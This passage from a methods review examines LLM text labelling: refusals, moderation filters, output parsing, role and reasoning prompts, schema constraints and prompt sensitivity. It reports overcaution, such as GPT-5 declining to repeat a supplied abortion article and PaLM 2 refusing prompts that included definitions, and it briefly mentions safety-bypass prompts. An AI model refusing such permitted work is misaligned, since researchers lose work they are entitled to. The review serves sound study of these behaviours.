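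Dai and colleagues used these flags to estimate how often ChatGPT's users would meet a refusal. They counted an article as refused if either the GPT model refused it or the moderation tool flagged it. This assumes that ChatGPT withholds everything the tool flags, which they inferred from earlier research. GPT-5 itself refused 1.2% of the articles, half as many as the tool flagged. Between half and two thirds of GPT-5's estimated refusals therefore depend on that assumption.

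### OpenAI's rule on text that a user supplies

The *Model Spec* of 27 October 2025 tells the model to comply with limited requests to transform or analyse text the user has pasted in, even if the output would otherwise be prohibited. OpenAI lists classifying among the permitted tasks and names content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. It reasons that someone who already has a text gains little dangerous ability from a translation or a label. The model should not add harmful details, fill in missing parts, or use a link or title to retrieve prohibited material. These limits clearly allow the model to label a suicidal post "high risk", but they might not allow it to infer a suicide method that the writer only hints at.

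OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the *Model Spec*, on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. Their summaries don't mention this rule, though both updates include unspecified small edits.

The rule describes intended behaviour, which models might not follow. In September 2025, GPT-5 declined to repeat the article "Medical abortion" because of its "detailed medical instructions or dosages", although Dai and colleagues had supplied the text. This refusal came before the October version, and OpenAI's examples do not include repeating a text. But the argument that the user already has the text applies equally to repeating it.

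The *Model Spec* also says that OpenAI may take additional precautions "at a system level" against misuse. If the model refuses to label a pasted post, it is probably departing from its published rules, but it may have followed them fully if a filter blocked the post instead.

### The same prompt in the app, through the API and on another host

ChatGPT has sent sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user selected. In an entry dated 3 October 2025, OpenAI wrote that a router had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said it had now trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to respond to distress as well as the reasoning models did, and that the router would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant if the user had chosen automatic selection or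 a non-reasoning model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and has not said in any later entry up to August 2026 which model now receives such conversations.

The entry doesn't say whether the router can distinguish a user's own distress from a quotation. If it can't, a researcher who pastes 25 posts into one conversation could get labels from two models, and the most despairing posts would be the most likely to trigger the switch. OpenAI says ChatGPT will name the active model when asked, but asking after every post would add text to the conversation and could affect later labels.

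Other features of the app can also change the results. OpenAI revised the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant on 22 January 2026 to make its tone more conversational. In March 2026 it made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. A user classifying a few hundred texts could easily reach that limit partway through. The same month, existing conversations with GPT-5.1 switched automatically to newer models.

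A researcher using the API specifies the model and writes the system prompt. Older models can also remain available in the API for longer than in ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it made no change to the API.

Other companies that host OpenAI's models can add their own filters. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure cloud service filtered prompts and replies for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rated their severity as safe, low, medium or high and by default blocked anything rated medium or high. A graphic post about self-harm could therefore produce an error on Azure but a label through OpenAI's API, even with the same model and prompt. Microsoft may have changed these defaults since, and customers can adjust some of them, so a study that uses Azure should report its filter settings.

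### Refusals that cite length

Researchers can mistake the cause of even a clearly written refusal. In the first GPT-4.1 run, Dai and colleagues found 166 refusals, of which 103 (62%) gave the length of the text as the reason. A typical one said that repeating so much text was "not practical here". Counting all 166 as objections to sensitive content would have greatly overstated how often the model objected to it.

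From mid-August 2025, Dai and colleagues cut each of these articles to its first 19,000 characters, about the median length, and tried again. GPT-4.1 then repeated some of them but still refused others as too long. The researchers doubt that length was always the real reason. When GPT-4.1 refused the article "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", it called the text very long but also "sensitive". The article is longer than about 97% of the collection, yet GPT-4.1 repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

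Cutting an article can't show whether its length or its content caused a refusal, because the cut changes both. If the second half describes a massacre, the model may accept the first half because it is shorter or because the massacre is gone. A better test would compare sensitive and harmless articles of the same length, then vary the length of each.

The published averages show how much depends on this. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the entries and GPT-5 1.2%, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are

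$$3.9\% \times (1 - 0.698) \approx 1.2\%, \qquad 1.2\% \times (1 - 0.052) \approx 1.1\%$$

Nearly the whole difference disappears. Even with GPT-4.1's highest rate in any run, 5.1%, about 1.6% would remain. GPT-5 may just repeat long texts more readily. The original interpretation could still be right if content was the real reason for many of GPT-4.1's complaints about length, but the study can't show how many.

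Article length may also have affected the ranking of topics. GPT-4.1 refused articles about American political figures most often, especially Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Articles about prominent politicians tend to be long, so the ranking doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was avoiding politics.

Labelling should produce fewer refusals of this kind, because the model writes only a word even when it reads a long text. Researchers could still misjudge why a reply has no label, since the cause may be a technical limit even when the text is about suicide.

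### The same prompt on a later date

Providers can change a model's replies while a researcher's prompt stays the same. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini less than a week after introducing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In March 2026, it described GPT-5.3 Instant as giving fewer unnecessary caveats. A count of hedges in ChatGPT's replies from February 2026 might have been out of date a month later.

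Dai and colleagues kept both the prompt and the articles fixed, so comparing their runs can reveal such changes. GPT-4.1 refused 3.6% of the entries on 18 August 2025, 4.8% on 26 August and 5.1% on 1 September. The 18 August run covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries, which may explain part of the rise. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2% over about the same period.

OpenAI's moderation tool was much steadier, with 89 or 90 flags in every complete run that summer. An older version, which Dai and colleagues date to July 2024, flagged only 12 of the same entries. OpenAI puts dates in the names of the tool's versions, such as omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A researcher can record this name along with the model's version and the date of the run.

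Changes on single topics are harder to interpret. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have responded to outside pressure over the war in Gaza. However, each topic had at most ten articles, so 60% is at most six refusals. Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation tool showed a similar increase.

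The evidence for a change on abortion is stronger. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the topic rose from 0% to 20% because it refused just two articles, and GPT-4.1's rate reached 30% about a week later. Dai and colleagues then sent GPT-4.1 the article "Abortion", which it had newly refused, 100 more times. It explicitly refused 88 times and failed to repeat the text in other ways the other 12 times. If the explicit refusal rate had been 88% all along, there would have been only about a 1% chance of two consecutive runs without an explicit refusal of that article. A real change is therefore likely, although its cause is unknown. A Texas bill against mailing abortion pills was in the news at the time, but OpenAI announced no policy change.

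The repeats also showed that a single run can miss frequent refusals. GPT-4.1 had not refused the article "Anti-abortion movements" in the scheduled runs, but it refused it in 75 of 100 repeats. At a 75% refusal rate, one request on each of two dates would give different results, and so suggest a change, 37.5% of the time even if the rate had stayed the same.

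## Instructions about format, role and reasoning

A program may fail to read a reply even if it passes every filter and contains the correct label. In March 2023, Amin and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label five personality traits as low or high, using bullet points. Some replies read "Openness: Low", others "Low in Openness" or "Low: Openness", and some listed all five traits on one line, separated by commas. On all three tasks, ChatGPT sometimes began with a phrase such as "Here is my guess for" or "Based on the statement". The researchers had to write regular expressions to handle these variations.

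A prompt can reduce this work by telling the model exactly what to write, but the program still needs a rule for reading the reply. A lenient rule searches for a label anywhere in the reply, so it can record a hedge as a label. It can also pick the wrong label when one label contains another, which is why *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) looked for "very positive" before "positive". *On Prompt Sensitivity of ChatGPT in Affective Computing* (Amin and Schuller, 2024) used a strict rule, which removed punctuation, spaces and a few fixed prefixes such as "label:", then accepted the reply only if a permitted label was all that remained. This rule doesn't mistake a hedge for an answer, but it rejects "The tweet is negative". The parse rate, the share of replies from which a program can read a valid label, therefore depends on the rule as well as the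 model.

### The August 2023 prompt

For their larger evaluation in August 2023, Amin and colleagues stated the answer format twice in the system prompt, once with the task and again in bullet points that banned explanations and phrases like "My guess is". They sent each text alone as the user's message. Very few replies on single-label tasks broke the format, and they credit the system prompt and the repetition for this.

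They changed all of this at once and gave no parse rate, so the evaluation can't show which change mattered most. They had also made the personality question easier to answer in a fixed form. The March prompt asked for five traits together, while the August prompt asked about one at a time. If each of five answers had a 2% chance of being unreadable, independently of the others, almost 10% of the combined replies would contain at least one unreadable answer.

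The same instructions worked less well when the answer had several parts. In one task, the models had to list every feature that a restaurant or laptop review commented on, with the reviewer's opinion of each. For the invented sentence "The soup was cold but the waiter was kind", the list would be soup (negative) and waiter (positive). The prompt prescribed the form of each bullet point and banned any other text, but the models still improvised the format or altered the words. GPT-4 scored 71.5% at finding the features in one set of restaurant reviews, compared with 87.0% for the older GPT-3.5. Amin and colleagues looked at a few of GPT-4's answers and found that it had identified the right features but included neighbouring words too, so part of its low score reflects disagreement about where a phrase ends.

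### Fifteen prompts on the same texts

Amin and Schuller ran the first controlled comparison in this line of work. They took 1,000 texts for each of three tasks from the August test sets: tweets for sentiment, Wikipedia comments for toxicity, and headlines from HuffPost and the satirical site The Onion for sarcasm. One version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, labelled every text once with each of 15 prompts at temperature 0.

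The Base prompt told the model to guess the label and reply with only one expression. All the other prompts built on it, so they all contained the word "guess", and the study can't show that word's effect. The Expert prompt added one sentence before the Base prompt, such as "You are a world-class expert at Sarcasm Detection." The Expert Detailed prompt was the Expert prompt plus the bullet points from August. The Ignorant prompt described the model as a confused person who was "just barely guessing", and the Python Expert prompt described it as an expert programmer whose main objective was to help with Python.

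With the step-by-step prompt, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, ChatGPT had to give observations about the text, then a prediction, then only the label on the last line. The Expert step-by-step prompt added the expert sentence. The table shows, in percent, the share of replies that the program could read and the accuracy among those replies.

| Prompt | Readable, sentiment | Readable, toxicity | Readable, sarcasm | Accuracy, sentiment | Accuracy, toxicity | Accuracy, sarcasm |
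|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 97.5 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 77.9 | 87.9 | 62.2 |
| Expert | 98.8 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
| Expert Detailed | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.4 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Ignorant | 99.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| Python Expert | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 59.5 |
| Step-by-step | 89.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 64.9 |
| Expert step-by-step | 90.5 | 96.3 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 71.4 | 63.3 |

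Expert Detailed had the best parse rates overall, but its accuracy was within about a point of the Base prompt's on every task. The Ignorant prompt had the highest parse rate on sentiment and some of the worst accuracy, so a researcher who chose a prompt by its parse rate could easily have chosen an inaccurate one.

### One sentence about expertise

The expert sentence raised accuracy on sarcasm from 62.2% to 72.1%. The 42 replies that the program could not read are too few to explain this gain, and unweighted average recall also rose, from 60.5% to 73.2%. On the August version of the same task, GPT-3.5 scored 59.1% and GPT-4 scored 66.7%. Adding the sentence therefore made a bigger difference than switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, although the two studies used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different numbers of headlines.

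Amin and Schuller tested three pairs of prompts that differed only in a sentence telling the model it is an expert. The table gives the change in accuracy for each pair, in percentage points. In the step-by-step prompt for toxicity, the sentence cut accuracy from 80.7% to 71.4%. The sarcasm results don't show that the sentence itself makes a model better at that task. Expert Detailed opened with the same sentence but scored only 63.2%, so adding rules about the format wiped out nearly all of the gain seen without them.

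| Prompt that received the sentence | Sentiment | Toxicity | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.7 | −0.3 | +9.9 |
| Step-by-step | −0.9 | −9.3 | −1.6 |
| Step-by-step with "take a deep breath" | −1.3 | −2.4 | +1.6 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the nine comparisons, and the average change was −0.6 points. The two large changes were in opposite directions, which Amin and Schuller describe as hypersensitivity to specific parts of the prompt. The phrase "take a deep breath" had similarly inconsistent effects on toxicity, where it changed accuracy by −0.5 points in the plain step-by-step prompt and by +6.4 in the Expert version. A researcher could not have predicted these effects from anything about sarcasm or toxicity, so the only way to find out whether such a sentence helps is to test it on labelled texts.

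The study tested only one version of GPT-3.5, and a newer model may be affected much less by the same sentences. The results still matter when reading papers from that period, because many of them used one prompt with an expert role and reported the score as the model's ability.

### Ignorant, greedy and irrelevant roles

The Ignorant prompt cut accuracy on toxicity from 87.9% to 67.2%. Sarcasm fell by only 3.9 points, and Amin and Schuller infer that the model was acting the part: it changed answers it could have given confidently, which did more damage on an easy task than on a hard one. But the model had less to lose on sarcasm. A classifier that ignores the text has an unweighted average recall of 50%, and on sarcasm the Base prompt reached only 60.5%. The share of its advantage over 50% that disappeared under the Ignorant prompt is

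$$\text{sarcasm: } \frac{60.5-52.1}{60.5-50} = 80\%, \qquad \text{toxicity: } \frac{87.9-63.3}{87.9-50} = 65\%, \qquad \text{sentiment: } \frac{78.4-72.2}{78.4-50} = 22\%$$

By this measure, performance fell most on the hard task. The pattern across tasks is not good evidence that the model was playing a role, though it may well have been.

The Python Expert prompt was almost as harmful on toxicity, where accuracy fell to 70.5%. Amin and Schuller blame the irrelevant expertise. But the prompt also told the model that its main objective was to help with programming, which conflicts with the labelling task. A prompt that mentioned the Python skills without the objective would show which of the two lowered accuracy.

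Casting the model as a professional gambler who earns money by predicting labels did not help either. On toxicity, accuracy fell to 78.1% with this prompt and to 72.8% with a longer version that told the model to maximize its profit by predicting "as best as you can". On sentiment and sarcasm, both gambler prompts scored between 1.0 and 2.6 points below the Base prompt.

### Thinking step by step

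When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning becomes part of the text it uses to predict the label. This can help if the reasoning is good, but the program then has to find the label in a long reply. GPT-3.5 often failed to put the label alone on the last line, even though anything else was "strictly forbidden" in the prompt. On sentiment, the program could find a label in 89.6% of the replies, compared with 97.5% for the Base prompt.

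Many of the unreadable sentiment replies may have said "neutral", though Amin and Schuller don't report what those replies contained. In a follow-up test, they sent the model its own reasoning and told it to extract the label and output nothing else. This made 99.5% of the toxicity replies and all of the sarcasm replies readable, but only 92.9% of the sentiment replies. If the label's position had been the only problem, the follow-up should have fixed sentiment too. Sentiment is also the one task with an obvious third answer, which the August prompt explicitly ruled out and the 2024 prompts did not.

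The follow-up, which collected labels by asking the model to repeat its own conclusion, also changed some of them. On sarcasm, accuracy fell from 64.9% of 996 readable replies to 61.5% of 1,000. The number of correct labels therefore fell from about 646 to 615, so at least 31 headlines lost a correct label.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on toxicity. It raised accuracy by 2.3 points on sentiment and 2.7 on sarcasm, but neither gain was statistically significant. The gains also exclude unreadable replies, which overstates the accuracy of a prompt that leaves more texts without a label.

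Amin and Schuller also tried an emotional appeal, which users of chat models had recommended online. When they added a sentence containing "I will be fired and lose my job", the parse rate on sentiment dropped from 89.6% to 81.8%, and accuracy hardly changed on any task. The sentence ended by asking for only the label, which contradicts the request for written reasoning, so the contradiction may have lowered the parse rate rather than the appeal. The test still gives no reason to use such appeals.

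Reducing randomness improved results more reliably. Amin and Schuller had the model label each text nine times at each of several settings, using the Expert Detailed and step-by-step prompts. Accuracy was highest at temperatures of 0.3 or below. They also varied top-p, a setting that limits the model's choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With Expert Detailed and a top-p of 0.5, the labels were practically the same every time, which suggests that the model usually gave one label a probability above one half.

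### Output limited to a fixed set of labels

Researchers can also use software to enforce a format instead of requesting it in the prompt. They supply a schema, which describes the fields a reply must contain and the values each field may take. For the rail tweet, the schema could require one field called "sentiment" with "positive" and "negative" as the only values, and the reply would be `{"sentiment": "negative"}`. This reply is in JSON, a notation that most programming languages can read directly. Open-source tools already enforced formats when ChatGPT was new, and OpenAI added schema enforcement to its API in August 2024.

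OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how this works. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows at that point and sets the probability of all others to zero. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of token *k* is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_{v \in A} p_v} \quad \text{if } k \in A, \qquad p'_k = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

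For the rail tweet, "Negative" had a probability of 0.80 and "Positive" 0.06. When only these two answers are allowed, the probability of "Negative" rises to 0.93, and the model can't begin its reply with "The tweet appears". OpenAI had also trained its new GPT-4o model to follow complicated schemas. In OpenAI's own test, compliance was 93% with the training alone and 100% with the constraint added. An earlier GPT-4 from June 2023 had scored below 40%.

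The constraint removes hedges from the output without increasing the model's confidence in the answer. Like a comparison of the labels' first-token probabilities, it produces a label even when the model would otherwise have written something else. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that a model may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema, and recommends telling the model what to return in that case. A labelling schema would then need a value such as "not applicable", which brings back the problem of models overusing an extra label.

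### How a refusal appears

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both allow a refusal to break the schema. OpenAI's API returns the refusal in a separate field or as a separate item, so a program can count refusals without searching for phrases like "I can't assist". Replies cut off by the token limit and those interrupted by a content filter each have their own marker. Researchers can now easily distinguish these three causes of a missing label, which looked the same in a 2023 spreadsheet.

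Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar arrangement, in which the API gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. Anthropic warns that software that monitors only errors will miss refusals, because the request counts as successful. The researcher still pays for a refused request, and Anthropic says that sending it to the same model again usually produces another refusal. Researchers who query Claude should save the stop reason with every label.

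Three other details of Anthropic's system can affect a labelling study. Switching on a schema automatically adds a system prompt that explains the format, so the constraint also changes the prompt. The model may capitalize a label differently from the schema, and a program that checks for exact matches could reject "Very Negative" where the schema has "Very negative". A field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal, so Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. In 2024, OpenAI had suggested such a reasoning field to improve answers.

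An open model can't refuse if a researcher restricts its output to the labels, as Cook and Song did. If the model's most likely reply to a suicidal post is a refusal, the restriction forces it to answer "yes" or "no" instead, and nothing in the output shows that this happened.

### Whether the constraint changes the labels

Cook and Song compared free and constrained replies from 11 open models on five text datasets with 3 to 151 possible labels. The tasks included classifying sentiment, the topics of posts in online discussion groups and customers' requests to a bank. Averaged over nine models, accuracy was 72.4% for free replies and 72.3% for constrained ones. Replies in JSON scored 72.3% when the prompt only asked for the format and 71.5% when the software enforced it. Constraints could correct little because few replies were invalid without them. For Google's Gemma 4 models, the share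 was between 0.01% and 0.22%.

The averages leave out two small Llama models, and the constraint harmed the smaller one, Llama 3.2 1B. On the bank requests, the constraint corrected the label for 1.7% of the texts that the model had otherwise got wrong, but made a correct label wrong for 11.6%. If a model would otherwise begin with "Answer:" or a bullet point, the constraint makes it choose among tokens to which it gives very low probability, and that choice can be close to random.

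Many labels can also change while accuracy stays about the same. When Qwen3 14B rated sentences on a five-level sentiment scale, enforcing JSON made 7.5% of the labels newly right and 8.9% newly wrong. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the label went from right to wrong or from wrong to right for about one sentence in six. Cook and Song's software, rather than the model, wrote the opening characters of the JSON reply, which may be enough to change the label in uncertain cases. A researcher who started enforcing JSON halfway through a project would therefore mix two somewhat different sets of labels.

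Replacing the labels with single letters lowered accuracy more than the constraint did. The average drop was between 3 and 6 points, with or without a constraint, although Gemma 4 31B lost less than one point. Letters are convenient because each is a single token, but the model has to keep track of which letter stands for which label, and this is harder with dozens of labels.

Constraints help researchers who can see token probabilities. Cook and Song measured how often a randomly chosen correct label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. The figure was about 74% to 77% for confidence calculated from the constrained probabilities, and 59% to 66% for confidence that the models gave in words or numbers. Confidence given on a five-step verbal scale matched average accuracy better but was less useful for finding the individual labels to check by hand.

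Cook and Song used one prompt per method, did not let the models reason before answering, and tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further in other tests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running such models, reports that asking three models for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The small loss for Qwen3 8B is close to Cook and Song's figure of 0.6, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

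*The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a schema lowered scores on a calendar task by 43.5 points for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Every reply matched the schema with and without enforcement, so checking the format would not have revealed the loss. Unlike a choice between two labels, the task required several correct values at once. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested enforcement on larger models, GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini, which had to extract information from 115 sources. Enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

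These results suggest that a schema is fairly safe for simple labels on a capable model and risky on a small one. The results come mostly from open models, and the tests of commercial models involved extraction. A researcher can check this for a particular study by running a few hundred labelled texts with and without the schema.

### Reasoning built into the model

Many recent models can reason separately before they reply, so the reply can contain only the label. This removes the main practical drawback of the 2024 step-by-step prompts. Whether the reasoning improves accuracy depends on the task.

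*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared direct answers with six ways of reasoning on five text-classification tasks, including sentiment and sarcasm. Asking large models to think step by step typically added 1 to 3 points, as did collecting several chains of reasoning and taking the majority label. More elaborate methods, in which the model explores branching lines of thought, often did no better than a direct answer and could make small models worse. Many of the methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. Moderate amounts of reasoning helped most, while very long reasoning caused some models, especially small ones, to choose the wrong label.

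Reasoning can help much more when the evidence needs analysis. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), models sorted astronomical observations into five classes. Switching on built-in reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. Judging the tone of a tweet is closer to the tasks Guo and colleagues used, so a gain of a few points is more realistic for sentiment.

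Built-in reasoning can still cause missing labels if the token limit is too low. In an early run in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen scored only 0.272 because the limit cut off its reasoning, although the low score looked like damage from the output format.

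## Small changes in wording and underspecified prompts

Prompt sensitivity is how much labels or scores change when the prompt's wording changes but the task stays the same, for example when a researcher writes "Select the label that fits this tweet" instead of "Which label fits this tweet?" Published measurements range from almost no change to very large changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

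### Spaces, greetings and tips

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested small prompt edits on 11 tasks, including sentiment, sarcasm, toxicity and grammar. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 gave 11,000 answers for each version of the prompt, at temperature 0. The baseline prompt asked for the label as a Python list, which a program can read easily. Each other version made one change to the baseline. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the versions. Llama's software strips spaces from the ends of a prompt, so the effect of an added space could only be tested on ChatGPT.

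| Change to the prompt | ChatGPT | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 78.6 | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| Space at the end | 78.4 | – | – |
| "Hello." at the start | 78.0 | 63.3 | 42.9 |
| "Thank you." at the end | 78.0 | 64.4 | 43.1 |
| Question turned into a command | 78.3 | 64.3 | 49.4 |
| "I won't tip by the way." | 78.0 | 63.1 | 35.3 |
| Promise of a $10 tip | 78.3 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
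| Promise of a $1,000 tip | 78.1 | 56.9 | 47.8 |
| JSON instead of a Python list | 78.5 | 68.8 | 46.1 |
| CSV instead of a Python list | 73.2 | 63.9 | 42.1 |

None of the greetings, spaces or tips moved ChatGPT's accuracy by more than 0.6 points, but a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of its 11,000 answers. Asking for a particular output format changed at least 10% of the answers compared with a prompt that left the format open. Accuracy varied much more for the smallest Llama model, rising almost 11 points when the prompt promised a $10 tip and falling 6.5 when it said there would be no tip. Prompts written to get around safety restrictions lowered accuracy far more than any of these edits.

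The space may not have caused all 500 changes, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran one prompt five times on GPT-3.5 at a low temperature, and about 99% of the output was the same. A 1% difference would be about 110 answers out of 11,000, so the space probably caused most of the changes. The exact share is unknown because Salinas and Morstatter compared each edit with a single run of the baseline.

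A space can affect a label because it changes the tokens the model receives, and so the list of numbers **h** that the model computes from the prompt. For two labels *a* and *b*, the formula for token probabilities gives

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (\mathbf{w}_a - \mathbf{w}_b)\cdot\mathbf{h}$$

The model gives *a* a higher probability than *b* when this number is above zero, and a lower one when it is below. For the tweet about the late train, "Negative" had a probability of 0.80 and "Positive" 0.06, so the number is about 2.6 and a slight change in **h** won't reverse the label. If the probabilities were 0.47 and 0.45, the number would be only 0.04, and almost any edit could reverse the label. Small edits should therefore mostly change the labels of texts for which the top two probabilities are nearly equal, though these are not always the texts that human coders disagree about.

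### Labels that change and accuracy that doesn't

As Cook and Song's JSON test showed, labels can change without a visible change in accuracy. Suppose a researcher uses two prompts to label 50 positive and 50 negative tweets. Prompt A labels all the positive tweets correctly but also labels 10 negative tweets as positive. Prompt B labels all the negative tweets correctly but also labels 10 positive tweets as negative. Both prompts are 90% accurate, yet they disagree on 20 tweets.

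| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tweets labelled positive | 45 | 35 |
| Negative tweets labelled positive | 15 | 5 |
| Correct labels | 80 | 80 |
| All tweets labelled positive | 60 | 40 |

Of the twenty labels that change, ten go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so accuracy stays at 80%. But a researcher measuring public sentiment would report that 60% of tweets are positive with one prompt and 40% with the other.

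Adding a space to the end of ChatGPT's prompt had a similar effect on accuracy, which fell from 78.6% to 78.4%, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. If exactly 500 answers changed, each from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 261 became wrong and 239 became right. Salinas and Morstatter's accuracy figures don't show whether the changes favoured particular labels, as the changes in the example do.

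### Prompt design in social-science tasks

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, looked at how often each label appeared. They tested every combination of four prompt features: whether the prompt defined the labels, whether it asked for an explanation, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score for each label, and whether it was long or short. This gave 16 prompts each for toxicity, the stance of tweets towards a rumour, and the framing of news about gun violence. Sentiment had eight because no definitions were available. GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon 7B produced 362,928 annotations in total.

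The next table shows how each feature changed GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the other features. It covers only replies with a readable answer. Nearly all of GPT-3.5's replies had one, except on news frames.

| Feature | Toxicity | Sentiment | Rumour stance | News frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the labels | +3.7 | – | −0.3 | +14.6 |
| Request for an explanation | −0.1 | −9.9 | +4.1 | −12.1 |
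| Scores instead of a label | −5.4 | −10.5 | −16.4 | −14.2 |
| Short prompt | −4.2 | +3.5 | −3.4 | −5.5 |

Only the request for scores had a consistent effect. Shortening the prompts came closest to changing only the wording. GPT-3 rewrote the long prompts in about half as many words, and the researchers checked that no information was missing. Accuracy still changed by 3.4 to 5.5 points, rising in some cases and falling in others.

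When asked to explain its answers, GPT-3.5 labeled 54.4% of the film reviews neutral, up from 19.7% without the request. Human coders had labeled 389 of the 2,210 reviews neutral, or 17.6%. Accuracy against the human labels fell from 46.1% to 36.2%. A researcher without those labels would not have seen the drop and might have concluded that most reviewers had no strong opinion. Atreja and colleagues could not say what caused the shift.

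The same features affected the other models differently. Definitions helped GPT-3.5 with news frames, but PaLM 2 gave a readable answer to 40.4% of those requests without definitions and only 0.7% with them, because it often refused to answer when definitions were included.

### Definitions and synonyms for the labels

Mu and colleagues also found that definitions help only on some tasks. They tested GPT-3.5 and a 30-billion-parameter open model based on Meta's LLaMA on six tasks, mostly with tweets. Describing the task and its labels raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 51.5% to 59.2% on rumour stance and from 70.4% to 76.9% on hate speech. It changed accuracy by less than two points on the other four tasks. The open model's accuracy rose by 9.5 points on attitudes to vaccines but fell by 14.8 on complaints.

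Moving the instruction from before the tweet to after it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 62.9% to 74.3% on sarcasm but lowered it from 89.7% to 84.9% on complaints.

Mu and colleagues then replaced the names of the labels with synonyms. These are GPT-3.5's results on sarcasm, in percent:

| Labels in the prompt | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm / not sarcasm | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| Ironic / not ironic | 74.9 | 67.2 |
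| Insincere / sincere | 73.8 | 64.8 |
| Disingenuous / genuine | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Satire / not satire | 76.9 | 62.8 |

Even after accuracy rose from 62.9% to 77.8%, GPT-3.5 did worse than a program that always answered "not sarcasm". About 78.1% of the tweets were not sarcastic, so that program would have been more accurate than GPT-3.5 with any of these labels. With "disingenuous", macro-F1 rose by only 2.2 points, so the model was probably just applying the label to fewer tweets. "Ironic" raised macro-F1 by 7.5 points, which looks like a real improvement.

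A synonym can also change the task slightly, since a comment can be toxic without being hateful. On hate speech, accuracy ranged from 64.1% with "toxic" to 73.9% with "hateful". Taking the majority label across the synonyms beat the original names on three of the six tasks. This protected against the worst synonym but also reduced the benefit of a good one.

### Prompts that never state the task

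Pecher and colleagues argue that much of the variation in published results arises because many experiments used underspecified prompts, which leave out the task, the permitted labels, or both. Such prompts go back to GPT-3, which came before models were trained to follow instructions. For example, a prompt might consist of a film review followed by "All in all, the film was". A model might reasonably continue with "a delight", which captures the reviewer's opinion but matches neither "positive" nor "negative".

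Pecher and colleagues compared 10 minimal prompts with 10 instruction prompts on each of seven English datasets. The instruction prompts named the task and listed the labels, as in "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive." Three datasets covered film-review sentiment, news topics and emotions, and the other four contained multiple-choice questions. They tested five open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning.

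They took the models' answers both from the labels' probabilities and from the generated text. With minimal prompts, the two methods can give very different results for the same model. LLaMA 3.1 8B typically gave the labels probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, and its most likely next tokens were unrelated to the labels. Comparing these probabilities sometimes still gave a respectable accuracy. In the generated text, however, minimal prompts often did worse than random guessing, because the model continued the review instead of writing a label.

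Label probabilities can help a researcher choose a prompt. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, prompts that made the labels more probable tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.34 for LLaMA 2 13B, because that model could do well even when its label probabilities were low.

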